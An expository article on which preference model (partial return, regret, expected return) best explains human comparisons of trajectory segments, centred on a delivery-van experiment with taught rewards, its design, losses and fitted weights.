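# Human Experiments on Which Preference Model Explains Trajectory Comparisons

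## Comparing trajectory segments and the models of preference

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or a game character, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and moves to a new state. A reward function assigns a number to every step, and training searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much total reward as possible. Someone has to supply the reward function, which is hard for most tasks, and an agent that maximizes a badly chosen one can learn to do the wrong thing very well.

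An algorithm can learn a reward function from people's judgments of behavior. A person looks at two trajectory segments, which are short sequences of states and actions shown as video clips or as paths on a map, and picks the better one. After many such choices, the algorithm searches for a reward function that would explain them. To do this it needs a preference model, which is a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to the other, given a reward function. People might choose by the reward a segment collects, the quality of the decisions in it, the progress it makes, or something else, and each possibility gives a different formula. Since 2022 a small group of researchers has tested these formulas on people, mostly by teaching subjects a known reward function and checking which formula fits their choices.

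The oldest formula in common use counts only the reward inside the segment. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularized it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using clips one to two seconds long. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) say in *SP3O* that most of the literature still assumes it, though they doubt that it fits people. The main alternative scores a segment by how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the two as the mainstream options.

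The assumption matters because the algorithm uses it to interpret every choice. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables but picks them over ice cream for her health. An assistant that takes choices as evidence of immediate enjoyment will cook her more vegetables, when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with this example and proves a general result. If people weigh the reward they expect after a segment, while the algorithm assumes that they count only the reward inside it, then with unlimited comparisons of single steps the learned reward of each state equals its long-run value plus a constant. Intermediate states therefore get credit for the reward at the goal. In the paper's three-state example, the trained agent stays forever in an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, which is the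 worst policy available. It is less clear how often the mistake does this much damage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) simulated people who choose by decision quality and an algorithm that assumes they count reward. The resulting agents often behaved well, although errors in the learned function could push them to seek or avoid the end of the task. For the related problem of learning from demonstrations, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model of the human can produce large errors in the reward, but in its experiments the reward error kept falling as the human model improved. If this experimental result carries over to comparisons, it is worth finding out how people actually choose.

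### The choice rule and the loss

A segment of n steps contains n actions and n + 1 states, since it includes the state reached after the last action. It has no reward labels. The dataset records each answer as a pair of weights (μ₁, μ₂): (1, 0) if the person preferred segment A, (0, 1) if the person preferred B, and (½, ½) for no preference.

The preference models here all share one structure. A segment statistic f gives each segment a score, and a choice rule converts the two scores into a probability:

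P(A preferred to B) = exp f(A) / [exp f(A) + exp f(B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(f(B) − f(A))]

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp f(A) gives the second, which is the logistic function of f(A) − f(B), so the probability depends only on the gap between the two values. A gap of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, 2 gives 88 percent and 4 gives 98 percent. Economists and psychologists call this the Luce–Shepard choice rule, and statisticians call the version for pairs the Bradley–Terry model. The Elo system in chess similarly turns a difference in ratings into a chance of winning.

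Cross-entropy loss measures how well the probabilities fit. For N recorded choices it is

loss = −(1/N) Σ [μ₁ ln P(A preferred to B) + μ₂ ln P(B preferred to A)]

which is the average negative log probability that the model gave to what people actually chose. Lower is better. Coin-flipping scores −ln 0.5, or 0.693, on every choice. A prediction of 98 percent costs only about 0.02 when it comes true and about 4 when it fails, so a model pays heavily for confident mistakes.

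To learn a reward function, the algorithm fixes the preference model and adjusts the rewards to minimize the loss. The experimenter uses the same loss to test preference models, by fixing the rewards at the values the subjects learned and checking which model has the lower loss.

The scale of the rewards complicates testing. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of policies, because every policy's expected total changes by the same factor. But the segment statistics are sums and differences of rewards, so the gap between them also changes by that factor. Halving the rewards reduces a gap of 4 to 2, which lowers the predicted probability of choosing the better-scoring segment from 98 to 88 percent. Doubling them raises the gap to 8 and makes that choice nearly certain. The probability approaches 100 percent as the rewards grow very large and 50 percent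 as they approach zero.

The scale of reward therefore determines how noisy the choices are. Other papers write the noise as a separate number, either a temperature that divides the gap or, as in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a parameter β for human rationality. Nobody can tell from choices alone whether a person's rewards are twice as large or the person is half as noisy. Knox and colleagues point out that the distinction matters if the loss contains terms besides cross-entropy, because rescaling the rewards may affect those terms and a separate temperature will not.

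In an experiment on people, the reward values taught to subjects must be scaled before they go into the formula. Teaching a subject that a step costs one dollar does not establish how many dollars make up one unit of the logistic function. Knox and colleagues fitted a scale for each model by cross-validation before comparing losses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) searched a grid of scales for the one with the lowest loss. Without scaling, a model could lose merely because its statistic takes larger values. Noiseless accuracy avoids this problem. It is the share of choices that match a model which always picks the segment with the better statistic, so multiplying the statistic by a positive number does not change it.

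### Five ways to score a segment

Let s₀ be the state where a segment starts, sₙ the state where it ends, and rₜ the reward for step t, counting from zero. Future reward is not discounted, and there is no reward after the task ends.

Partial return is the sum of the rewards within the segment:

partial return = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

Every other statistic also uses state value, V(s), which is the expected total future reward from state s if the agent acts optimally from there. A state next to the goal has a high value even if the agent has collected nothing yet. Once the task has ended, the value is zero. Progress is the change in value over the segment:

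progress = V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Adding what the agent collected along the way gives the change in expected return:

change in expected return = partial return + V(sₙ) − V(s₀)

Before the segment, the best the agent could expect was V(s₀). Afterwards it has the partial return in hand and can expect V(sₙ) more, and the statistic is the difference between those two positions. Knox and colleagues also tried a version without the start state, because they found it plausible that people would ignore where a segment began. This is the expected-return model:

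expected return = partial return + V(sₙ)

Regret works action by action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. The regret of one step is V(s) − Q(s, a), the amount of expected reward that the action gives up compared with the best action there. For a segment,

regret = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

No term can be negative, because no action is better than the optimal one. A segment of only optimal actions has regret 0, and any other segment has positive regret. Because less regret is better, the choice rule uses the negative of regret as its statistic.

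When nothing in the task is random, this sum collapses. Each action then leads to exactly one next state, so Q(sₜ, aₜ) is just rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), and

regret = [V(s₀) − r₀ − V(s₁)] + [V(s₁) − r₁ − V(s₂)] + … + [V(sₙ₋₁) − rₙ₋₁ − V(sₙ)]

Every value between the start and the end appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Those cancel, leaving

regret = V(s₀) − [partial return + V(sₙ)]

So without randomness, regret is the start value minus the sum of partial return and end value. Reverse the sign and it is the change in expected return, or equally partial return plus progress. (With randomness the two differ, since regret ignores luck and the change in expected return includes it.)

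When there is no randomness, each of these statistics is a weighted sum of start value, partial return and end value. The weights, in that order, are (0, 1, 0) for partial return, (−1, 0, 1) for progress, (0, 1, 1) for expected return and (−1, 1, 1) for negative regret. Knox and colleagues also define a more flexible model that fits the three weights to people's choices to estimate how much each quantity counts.

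The value-based models require stronger assumptions about the person than partial return does. V(s) is the value under optimal behavior, so a regret model requires that the viewer can recognize good play on sight. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this will be less true when the viewer has little expertise. Assmus and colleagues object to regret for this reason, and propose a model in which the viewer adds to the segment's reward a rough estimate of the reward the agent shown would get if it kept behaving the same way. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) goes further with bootstrapped return, which uses whatever value the person believes the end state has, even if that belief is wrong.

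Using regret also takes more computation. State values depend on the reward function, which keeps changing during learning, so a regret-based algorithm has to keep re-estimating how much reward optimal behavior would get. An algorithm based on partial return only has to add up rewards. That simplicity is a fair reason for engineers to like partial return, but it isn't evidence that people choose that way.

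### A worked example

Knox and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a task in which every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy is to take the shortest path, so the value of a state is minus its distance from the goal. Suppose two segments of two steps each start five steps from the goal, where the value is −5. One moves straight toward the goal and ends three steps away, at a value of −3. The other moves directly away and ends seven steps away, at a value of −7.

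Both segments have a partial return of −2. The regret of the first is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The regret of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4, because it wastes two steps and two more are needed to undo them.

| Statistic | Toward the goal | Away from the goal | Predicted chance of choosing "toward" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Progress | +2 | −2 | 98% |
| Expected return | −5 | −9 | 98% |
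| Change in expected return | 0 | −4 | 98% |
| Regret (lower is better) | 0 | 4 | 98% |

Moving both segments further from the goal doesn't change their regrets, because it lowers the start and end values equally. The 98 percent prediction depends on the scale of the reward. If the penalty per step were a quarter as large, the gap in regret would be 1 and the prediction would be 73 percent. The 50 percent prediction is the same at every scale, so no noise setting can make a partial-return model favor the segment that moves toward the goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would favor that segment, and in the data they had already collected from people, regret predicted choices better than partial return.

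Such ties are common. In chess or soccer, if all the reward comes with the final result, any two segments from the middle of a game have the same partial return. The models can also predict opposite preferences. In another illustration by Knox and colleagues, one segment shows a car speeding toward a brick wall and ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash escapes with only a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash penalty, but the second has the lower regret because the driver did the best thing possible in a bad position.

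The two-segment task also shows a limit on what can be learned from choices based on partial return. If the reward for every step increases by 2, from −1 to +1, the partial return of both segments rises from −2 to +2 and the predicted chance of choosing either one stays at 50 percent. The prediction stays the same for any pair of segments of equal length, because the added amounts cancel. But the best policy is now to wander forever without reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues use this case to show that if people chose between segments of equal length purely by partial return, an algorithm could not tell from their choices whether the agent should finish the task or avoid finishing it. Choices based on regret do carry that information, because the change in reward changes which actions are optimal.

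### When the models make the same prediction

A pair of segments can test two preference models against each other only if the models make different predictions about it, and for many pairs their predictions are the same.

With no randomness, regret and the change in expected return give the same probability for every pair, as the canceling sum above already implies. If the two segments also start in the same state, the expected-return model agrees with them. Both segments then have the same V(s₀), which drops out of the gap:

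gap = [partial return of A + end value of A] − [partial return of B + end value of B]

This is why the last three rows of the table have the same prediction. If the task is deterministic and the two segments in each pair start in the same state, the comparisons cannot show whether people take the start state into account, however many people answer.

The models make different predictions when the segments start in different states. Suppose the reward is still −1 per step, and one segment starts nine steps from the goal and moves two steps closer, while the other starts three steps from the goal and moves two steps away. The first has regret 0 and the second has regret 4, so the regret model gives the first a 98 percent chance of being preferred. The first ends seven steps from the goal and the second ends five steps from it, so their expected returns are −9 and −7. The expected-return model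 therefore gives the second segment an 88 percent chance, because it ends closer to the goal and the model doesn't account for where each segment started. The partial returns are again equal.

Partial return makes the same predictions as the other three models when, in addition to the shared start and the absence of chance, both segments end the task. The end values are then zero, so the segments differ only in the reward collected. Comparing two complete attempts at a task under these conditions therefore cannot show whether people choose by reward or by regret. Much of the training of language models on human feedback comes close to this case, because the two responses answer the same prompt and the algorithm treats each response as a single, self-contained decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the preference models become effectively equivalent there, and expect the choice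 of model to matter more once training covers longer chains of decisions.

Progress alone leaves out the collected reward. In a deterministic environment, it therefore agrees with regret on pairs with equal partial returns, as in the worked example, but can disagree with it on other pairs. For example, an agent that takes a shortcut with a large penalty may make more progress than one that takes a detour with a small penalty, and still have higher regret.

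An experiment that compares partial return with regret therefore needs segments that end before the task does or that start in different states. To test whether people consider the start state, it must include pairs with different start states. To separate regret from the change in expected return, it needs a task that involves chance.

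## How the delivery-task experiment was designed

A choice between two segments depends on what a person values and how they use those values to judge each segment. An experimenter who knows neither can learn little from the choice. Suppose someone prefers a segment in which a van drives toward its destination to one in which it drives away. Under a regret model, the person prefers it because the other segment wastes moves. If the rewards are free to vary, a partial-return model can explain the choice equally well by assuming that the person attaches a small reward to every move in the right direction.

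Knox and colleagues removed this freedom by choosing the rewards themselves. In a study posted in 2022 and later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, they taught subjects an invented reward function, collected comparisons from them, and checked which preference model best predicted the answers given that reward function. They also had an algorithm learn a reward function from the comparisons without seeing the one taught to the subjects, then used the taught one to score the resulting policy.

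Researchers had used hidden metrics in this way before. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated bus drive around a grid. The bus earned 6 for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car, and each participant's pay was proportional to its earnings. A neural network learned to predict the rewards from the faces. To check whether the faces held enough information, six of the researchers watched recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the three rewards. Five did better than random guessing on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin. Knox, who worked on both studies, and the rest of the delivery-task team instead paid participants a flat fee and relied on teaching.

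### The task

The subject watches a yellow van on a map of 10 by 10 cells. Each action is an attempt to move the van one cell up, down, left or right. An episode ends when the van reaches its destination or hits a sheep.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching the destination | +50, and the episode ends |
| Hitting a sheep | −50, and the episode ends |
| Moving onto white road | −1 |
| Moving onto brick | −2 |
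| Coin in the cell | +1, on top of the road cost |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1, on top of the road cost |

Moving onto a white cell with a coin therefore costs nothing, and moving onto a brick cell with a roadblock costs 3. If a move would take the van into a house or off the map, the van stays where it is and incurs the cost of the surface under it.

Coins remain in place after the van drives over them, but circling a coin is never profitable because a coin can at best cancel the cost of the road beneath it. From every cell, the best plan is to get to the destination. Because the coins are permanent, the van's location is the whole state, which makes the value of every cell simple to compute. Nothing in the task is random, so regret and the change in expected return make the same predictions here.

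Knox and colleagues wanted bad behavior to be easy to spot and the best behavior to be hard to work out. Anyone can see that a van has hit a sheep or doubled back, but finding the best route takes arithmetic that a subject with a few seconds per comparison will not do for every pair. For example, if a roadblock stands on a straight road, the van loses 1 extra point by driving through it and 2 by taking a detour that adds two moves on white road, so it should hit the roadblock. If three brick cells lie ahead instead, the van loses 3 extra points by driving straight on, so the same detour is better. Two coins along the detour would make up for the 2 points it loses.

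They considered this mix of easy and hard judgments typical of many real tasks. It also puts the regret model at a disadvantage, because its formula uses the exact optimal values while the subject has to guess them. If the model still predicts choices well, the reason can't be that the best move was always obvious. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because people might ignore the quality of decisions or misjudge it.

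### The session

The team recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Subjects had to be in the United States, have completed at least 100 jobs on the site, and have an approval rating of at least 99 percent. Each received $5, which is $15 an hour at the pilot study's median time of about 20 minutes.

A session starts with instructions that avoid the words "reward" and "return". They give every payoff in dollars and describe the goal as the best financial outcome for the van. Between the instructions, the subject drives the van on practice maps that each teach one or two rules. A subject could add up the dollars in a segment after only reading a list of payoffs, but needs some experience driving from similar positions to judge how promising the van's position is. Without that experience, a subject could hardly follow a regret model even if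 inclined to. The training ends with two episodes on the map used in the comparisons, which matters because a cell's value depends on the layout around it.

The subject then compares 40 to 50 pairs of segments in random order. In the talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox gives the question as "Which shows better behavior?", and its wording matters. The subject can answer left, right, same or can't tell. "Same" means that the two segments are equally good. Knox and colleagues left out the "can't tell" answers, which express no judgment, though they note that one could try to extract information from them. Their data therefore cover only the comparisons that people felt able to make, which are probably the easier ones.

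A seven-question survey comes last, to check whether the lesson worked. It asks what the goal is, what happens when the van runs into a house, a sheep or a roadblock, what happens in the brick area, and whether driving through a roadblock or over brick can ever be a good choice, which it can. The team excluded people with low scores and people who preferred a collision with a sheep, leaving 50 subjects. They gave 1,812 usable answers about 1,245 different pairs, an average of 36 answers per subject.

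### Choosing which pairs to show

Knox and colleagues chose pairs based on what the models predict, because the models agree on many randomly chosen pairs, which would have made those pairs a poor test. They listed every possible segment of three moves on the map and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They then plotted each pair by how much more partial return one segment has than the other and how much more progress it makes.

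The partial return model predicts no preference wherever two segments have equal partial return, whatever their difference in progress. In a task without randomness, the regret model predicts no preference wherever the differences in partial return and progress cancel out, for example where one segment has a partial return 2 higher but makes 2 less progress. Each condition forms a straight line through the center of the chart, and the models predict opposite preferences in the wedges between the lines.

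In segment A of a pair from one of these wedges, the van could move onto a coin one cell further from the destination than its starting point, back off and move onto it again. In segment B, it could drive three cells straight toward the destination. All the road involved is white, and there are no other objects nearby. A has a partial return of 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 and B has −3, so A is ahead by 2. But A ends one cell further from the destination and B ends three cells closer, so A is behind by 4 in progress. The partial-return model gives A an 88 percent chance of being preferred. The regret model includes both differences, which put A behind by 2 overall, so it gives B an 88 percent chance.

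The team chose a set of points that covered a wide range of the chart, with many in the wedges, and discarded all pairs that fell at other points. They sorted the pairs at each point into four groups. In two groups, neither segment ends the task, and in the other two, both segments end it in the same cell. In each case, the segments start in the same cell in one group and in different cells in the other. The team put up to 20 pairs from each group at each point into a pool and gave each subject a random draw from it.

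Grouping the pairs by starting cell matters because only pairs with different starts can show whether people take the start into account. The map has so many possible starting cells that almost all pairs in a purely random draw would have had different starts, leaving very few with a shared start for comparison.

In every first-stage pair, both segments contain the same number of moves before the task ends. Knox and colleagues later ran a second stage with two new kinds of pair, solely to help the partial-return model learn a reward function, which it had failed to do from the first-stage answers. In the first kind, one segment ends the task and the other does not. For the second kind, the team took a segment that ends the task on its third move and removed its first one or two moves. The shortened segment starts further along the same path, ends the task sooner and collects no reward in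 the remaining time.

The models can also make different predictions about these shortened segments. If the van reaches the destination in three moves over white road, it collects −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. A segment with only the last move collects 50. Neither segment contains a mistake, so both have zero regret and the regret model predicts an even split. The partial-return model gives the one-move segment an 88 percent chance of being preferred, although it differs only in that the van started next to its destination.

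The first stage contributed 1,437 of the 1,812 answers, which leaves 375 for the second. Knox and colleagues report 311 for the second stage, which is inconsistent with the other two figures. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who reused the task, report 375 second-stage pairs for a control group that is probably the same set of people. The main analysis combined both stages into a single dataset.

### What a percentage means after oversampling

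The team deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree, and any overall percentage from this dataset depends on how common those pairs are. Suppose, for illustration, that people's choices match the regret model's prediction on 80 percent of the pairs where the models disagree, and that both models are right on 90 percent of the pairs where they agree. If the models disagree on a tenth of the pairs, regret is 89 percent accurate and partial return 83 percent. If they disagree on half, the figures are 85 and 55 percent. The gap grows from 6 points to 30 even though people behave the same way in both cases.

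The cap of 20 pairs per group changes the mixture further, because a point on the chart with a million possible pairs gets no more weight than a point with 20. This is sensible if the aim is to see how choices vary across the chart, but the dataset does not resemble the clips a person would see while training a real agent. Those clips come from the agent's own attempts and change as it improves. Cross-entropy loss has the same limitation as accuracy, since it is also an average over the chosen pairs.

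Oversampling the pairs where the models disagree does not by itself favor regret or partial return, because having more of these pairs doesn't change which model leads among them. But the choice of points within the wedges could. If people followed regret when it differed greatly between the segments and partial return when regret differed only a little, an experimenter could make either model win by choosing where to sample. Knox and colleagues partly address this by plotting the share of people who chose each segment at every point on the chart, since the share at one point doesn't depend on how many pairs they drew from the others.

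For the same reason, accuracy figures from different experiments on this task are not directly comparable. In most of their later experiments on the delivery map, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave both segments in a pair the same starting cell and generated 428 of the 500 pairs from random moves. A model could score higher or lower on this different mixture of pairs even if people chose in the same way.

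### Weaknesses of a taught reward

Teaching subjects the reward gives the experiment a known answer, which comparisons in a natural setting lack, but subjects may just be applying a lesson. They have no reason of their own to care whether the van makes money, and their $5 payment doesn't depend on it. Someone who compares two clips of a household robot has aims that nobody taught them. Those aims may be vague or conflicting, and the person may judge the clips differently. The delivery task can't rule this out because it never has people judge by their own aims.

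The lesson may also influence which model fits best. The instructions describe the goal as the best financial outcome, and subjects get full marks on the survey for answering that the goal is to maximize profit. Subjects who take this seriously have a reason to consider the $50 at the destination, beyond the end of the segment, as the value-based models assume. The practice screens may have strengthened this effect by displaying regret under the name "opportunity cost". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this feature, but Knox and colleagues do not mention it. But seeing a list of dollar prices encourages people to add up what they see, which favors partial return. It is hard to tell which influence is stronger without varying the lesson.

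Subjects may also have had different rewards in mind from the ones they were taught. None of the seven survey questions asks for a dollar amount, so a subject could get full marks while believing that a coin is worth $5, and the analysis would still use $1. Such errors would bias the comparison between the models. Someone who overvalues coins will tend to choose segments like A in the example above, and so will appear to judge by partial return even if they think carefully about the whole route. The two practice episodes on the real map and the exclusion of people with low scores should reduce this problem, but the experiment did not directly measure what subjects believed the payoffs to be.

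I still expect that teaching participants the reward is the right starting point for this question, because a preference model is a claim about how a given reward turns into choices.

A flat fee gives subjects little reason to care about the van, but it doesn't reward them for following one of the models under test. Cui and colleagues gave subjects a stake in the outcome, which works when people only watch an agent and react to it. When people choose between segments, a stake requires a payment rule, and that rule can favor one of the models. Paying subjects the money collected in the segment they chose would train them to judge by partial return, while paying them more for choosing the segment with fewer mistakes would train them to judge by regret.

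## Which model best predicts people's choices

If people count only the reward inside a segment, the difference in partial return is enough to predict a choice. The partial-return model gives segment A the same chance of being chosen in every pair where it collects $1 less than segment B, whether A's van ends up beside the destination or far from it. Changing the scale of the rewards shifts that chance equally for all these pairs, so Knox and colleagues could test the model without first determining how noisy people's choices are.

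They took the pairs in which one segment was behind by exactly 1 and those in which it was behind by exactly 2, and checked whether people chose that segment more often when it made more progress. Only these two values had more than 30 answers and included both informative pairs where the segment had the lower regret and informative pairs where it had the higher. Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and uses only the order of the values, was 0.3 or more, with p below 0.0001. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, but each data point is a single noisy choice.

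The p-value is probably too low, because a standard test of this kind treats the answers as independent, and each subject gave about 36 of them. The result also doesn't show which part of progress people respond to. Progress is end value minus start value, so a subject who looked only at where the van ended up could produce the same correlation. Still, the correlation is evidence against a pure partial-return model, which predicts none. The chart of all the pairs is also evidence against that model, because the share of people choosing a segment rises with its progress as well as its partial return, roughly along the diagonal that the regret model predicts.

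### The losses

To find out which model best accounts for progress, Knox and colleagues computed each model's cross-entropy loss on the 1,812 answers, using the rewards they had taught participants. They divided the answers into ten parts and measured the loss on each part after fitting the model to the other nine. Partial return and regret each have one number to fit, the scale of the rewards. The flexible model has three weights to fit, one each for start value, partial return and end value.

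| Model | Numbers fitted | Loss | Average probability of the actual choice | Share of the three-weight model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flipping | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Partial return | 1 | 0.620 | 0.54 | 50% |
| Regret | 1 | 0.573 | 0.56 | 83% |
| Three weights | 3 | 0.548 | 0.58 | 100% |

The probabilities are geometric averages, calculated by undoing the logarithm in the loss, so a loss of 0.573 becomes exp(−0.573), or 0.56. The loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that 0.56, which looks barely better than a coin flip, is hard to interpret. A forecaster who gives a favorite a 74 percent chance in every pair, and whose favorite wins 74 percent of the time, has the same loss. The equivalent is about 69 percent for partial return and 76 percent for the three-weight model. These percentages are converted from the loss, while the measured accuracies come from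 later samples.

No model could reach a loss close to zero on these data, partly because the loss counts a "same" answer as half a choice for each segment. The lowest possible loss on such an answer is 0.693, which a model gets by predicting 50 percent. If a fifth of the answers were "same", for example, a model that predicted everything else perfectly would still have a loss of 0.139. The models also cannot predict a "same" answer as such, since they divide all the probability between A and B. They can only avoid confident predictions on pairs that subjects call the same. A model that gives A 88 percent has a loss of 1.13 when the subject answers "same".

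Disagreement between people also limits how well a model can predict their choices. If 70 percent of people choose A in some pair, a model that uses only the two segments can do no better than to predict A with 70 percent probability, because it has no information about who is answering. Its average loss is then 0.61.

The regret and partial return models differ by 0.047 log units per answer. Over 1,812 answers this adds up to about 85 log units, so the regret model gives the whole set of answers a probability about 10³⁷ times higher. The ratio is this large partly because the calculation treats every answer as separate evidence. The regret model almost certainly fits these answers better, but a claim about people in general rests on 50 subjects and one map. The team also oversampled pairs on which the models disagree, so the size of the gap would change with a different mix of pairs.

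The three-weight model is a useful benchmark for the other two because it contains both as special cases. With enough data it should fit at least as well as either, and Knox and colleagues saw no sign that it overfitted. It improves on coin-flipping by 0.145. Partial return achieves about half of that improvement and regret about five sixths. Partial return is therefore a useful description of these subjects' choices, but it leaves out a lot that regret captures. The three-weight model, which has two more free parameters than regret, fits better than regret by about 45 log units. Its fit is an upper limit only for models that add up the same three quantities, so a formula that uses other quantities could do better still.

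### What the three weights imply

The fitted weights, averaged over the ten rounds, were −0.18 on start value, 0.34 on partial return and 0.32 on end value. Dividing by the largest makes them easier to compare with the fixed models:

| Model | Start value | Partial return | End value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected return | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret (negated) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
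| Fitted to people | −0.53 | 1.0 | 0.94 |

The weights before rescaling also show how noisy the choices were. An extra dollar collected, with everything else equal, raises the chance of choosing a segment from 50 to only 58 percent. At the scale of the taught rewards, the chance would be 73 percent.

The weight on end value nearly equals the weight on partial return, so subjects treated a dollar the van could still earn much like a dollar it had already earned. The partial return model gives end value no weight, which is its clearest failure. The weight on start value has the sign that the regret model requires but only about half the size, so subjects seem to have given only partial credit for a bad starting position.

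Suppose one van starts ten cells from the destination and drives three cells closer, while another starts two cells away and drives three cells further off, all on plain white road. Both collect −3, but the van that drove the wrong way ends up nearer, five cells from the destination against seven. With the fitted weights, the van that drove toward the destination has a 69 percent chance of being preferred. Raising the start weight to its full size under regret, at the same scale, raises that chance to 88 percent. Setting the weight to zero, as the expected-return model does, lowers it to 34 percent.

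Knox and colleagues note that the fitted weights are closer to regret than to partial return, and the margin is wide. But the weight on the start, −0.53, is about halfway between what regret and expected return would give it. They report no loss for the expected-return model on these answers, so it is hard to tell from the weights alone whether ignoring the start completely would predict choices much worse than accounting for it fully. The comparison also omits the bootstrapped-return model, which ignores the start too and which Marklund and colleagues used in their proof about means and ends. The weights are averages over all the subjects, so −0.53 may not describe any one of them.

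The $50 at the destination may also partly explain the low start weight. In some pairs, one segment reaches the destination and the other stops short of it, so the $50 counts as partial return for the first van and as end value for the second. If the weight on end value were half the weight on partial return, arriving would be worth about $25 more in the model than being about to arrive. Unless nearly everyone preferred the segment that arrives, these pairs push the two weights closer together.

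Nothing comparable keeps the start weight high. Every segment starts with the $50 still ahead, so start values differ only by the cost of the road, which the team had deliberately made hard to work out. If subjects misjudged these smaller differences, the start weight would shrink while the end weight stayed high, even if people were equally bad at judging positions at both ends of a segment. Fitting the weights only to pairs in which neither van finishes would help separate the two explanations.

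### Testing for random answers

All these models assume that the chance of a mistake shrinks steadily as the gap between the segments grows. People also lose concentration or press the wrong key, and such mistakes can happen however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, without explaining the figure. Knox and colleagues added the same allowance to their models but let the data set the rate. If ε is the rate of random answers and P is the original prediction, the new prediction is

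P′ = (1 − ε) × P + ε/2

They started the fitting from rates of 1, 10 and 50 percent and kept the best test loss for each model. The models' losses were 0.620, 0.573 and 0.548, the same as before to three decimals. This surprised them, and they dropped the allowance from the rest of their analysis.

The subjects may still have made many mistakes, because the choice rule already allows for them. With the fitted weights, it predicts that people will choose a segment 42 percent of the time when its partial return is a dollar lower and the segments are otherwise equal. For close pairs, adding random answers also has almost the same effect as shrinking the reward scale. With a gap of 1, a random rate of 10 percent lowers the predicted chance of choosing the better segment from 73 to 71 percent, and so does multiplying the rewards by 0.89. The effects differ when one segment is much better. With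 a gap of 6, the random rate caps the prediction at about 95 percent, while the smaller scale still gives 99.5 percent. The test therefore depends mostly on how often people chose the far worse segment.

Excluding subjects who preferred a sheep collision removed many of those cases in advance, because no comparison in the task is more lopsided and someone who occasionally answers at random is likely to make that choice eventually. The remaining data are therefore weak evidence of how often an unfiltered worker answers at random. The test also doesn't address consistent mistakes about the payoffs.

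Adding an allowance for random answers made no difference to the partial-return model's loss, which suggests that a few extreme pairs were not hiding a better fit (provided that the fitting procedure would have found it). When one van reaches the destination and the other doesn't, their partial returns differ by about $50, and the model assigns a very high probability to one answer. A few answers against those predictions would raise the loss so much that the fitting would have to shrink the reward scale for every pair, leaving predictions near 50 percent where the difference is only $1 or $2. Partial return might then describe most choices well and still have a higher loss than its rival because of the extreme pairs. If so, the allowance should have lowered the loss, because it limits the effect of those pairs and would let the scale grow again.

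### Simpler rules that could fit as well

Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did, but the subjects' reasoning need not have resembled its formula. In this task, regret coincides with the change in expected return, so the loss of 0.573 would be the same whether subjects judged the van's decisions or how much better off the van was at the end. They could have done either without calculating optimal values, which the map made difficult.

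A subject could estimate progress fairly well by checking whether the van got closer to the destination. On plain white road, each cell closer adds a dollar of state value, so counting cells gives nearly the same answer as computing progress. This rule would produce the positive correlation between progress and choice that the correlation test found at a fixed partial return. Assmus and colleagues similarly observe that in tasks with a goal, people usually prefer the segment that ends nearer to it when partial returns are equal. A rule that also penalized sheep and roadblocks would agree with regret on many pairs.

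The fitted weights do not rule this out, even though the subjects' weight on partial return was far from zero and a pure progress model, with weights of (−1, 0, 1), puts no weight there. State value drops to zero when the task ends, so the progress formula treats a van that arrives from three cells away as having lost 48, while a person counting cells would see the arrival as a complete success. To describe that person, the three-weight model needs a positive weight on partial return, even if the person never adds up the dollars. Knox and colleagues did not fit a rule based on distance, so its loss on these answers is unknown.

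Some pairs would distinguish counting cells from the regret model. Suppose three brick cells lie straight ahead, followed by white road to the destination, and white road also runs alongside the bricks. One van drives over the bricks, pays $6, and ends three moves closer to the destination. The other moves one cell sideways and drives two cells along the white road. It pays $3 and ends only one move closer, but its full route to the destination is $1 cheaper. Someone who counts cells would prefer the first van, while the regret model predicts a slight preference for the second. Many answers to pairs like this would show whether people notice the quality of a decision when it conflicts with visible progress.

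People may also like to watch things improve. *Subjective functions* (2025) reviews experiments in which people preferred rising sequences of payments even when the total was lower, and preferred discomfort that decreased to discomfort that increased. A van whose prospects get better over three moves is somewhat like these sequences, so people could give its progress some weight because they like improvement, without judging what the van should have done.

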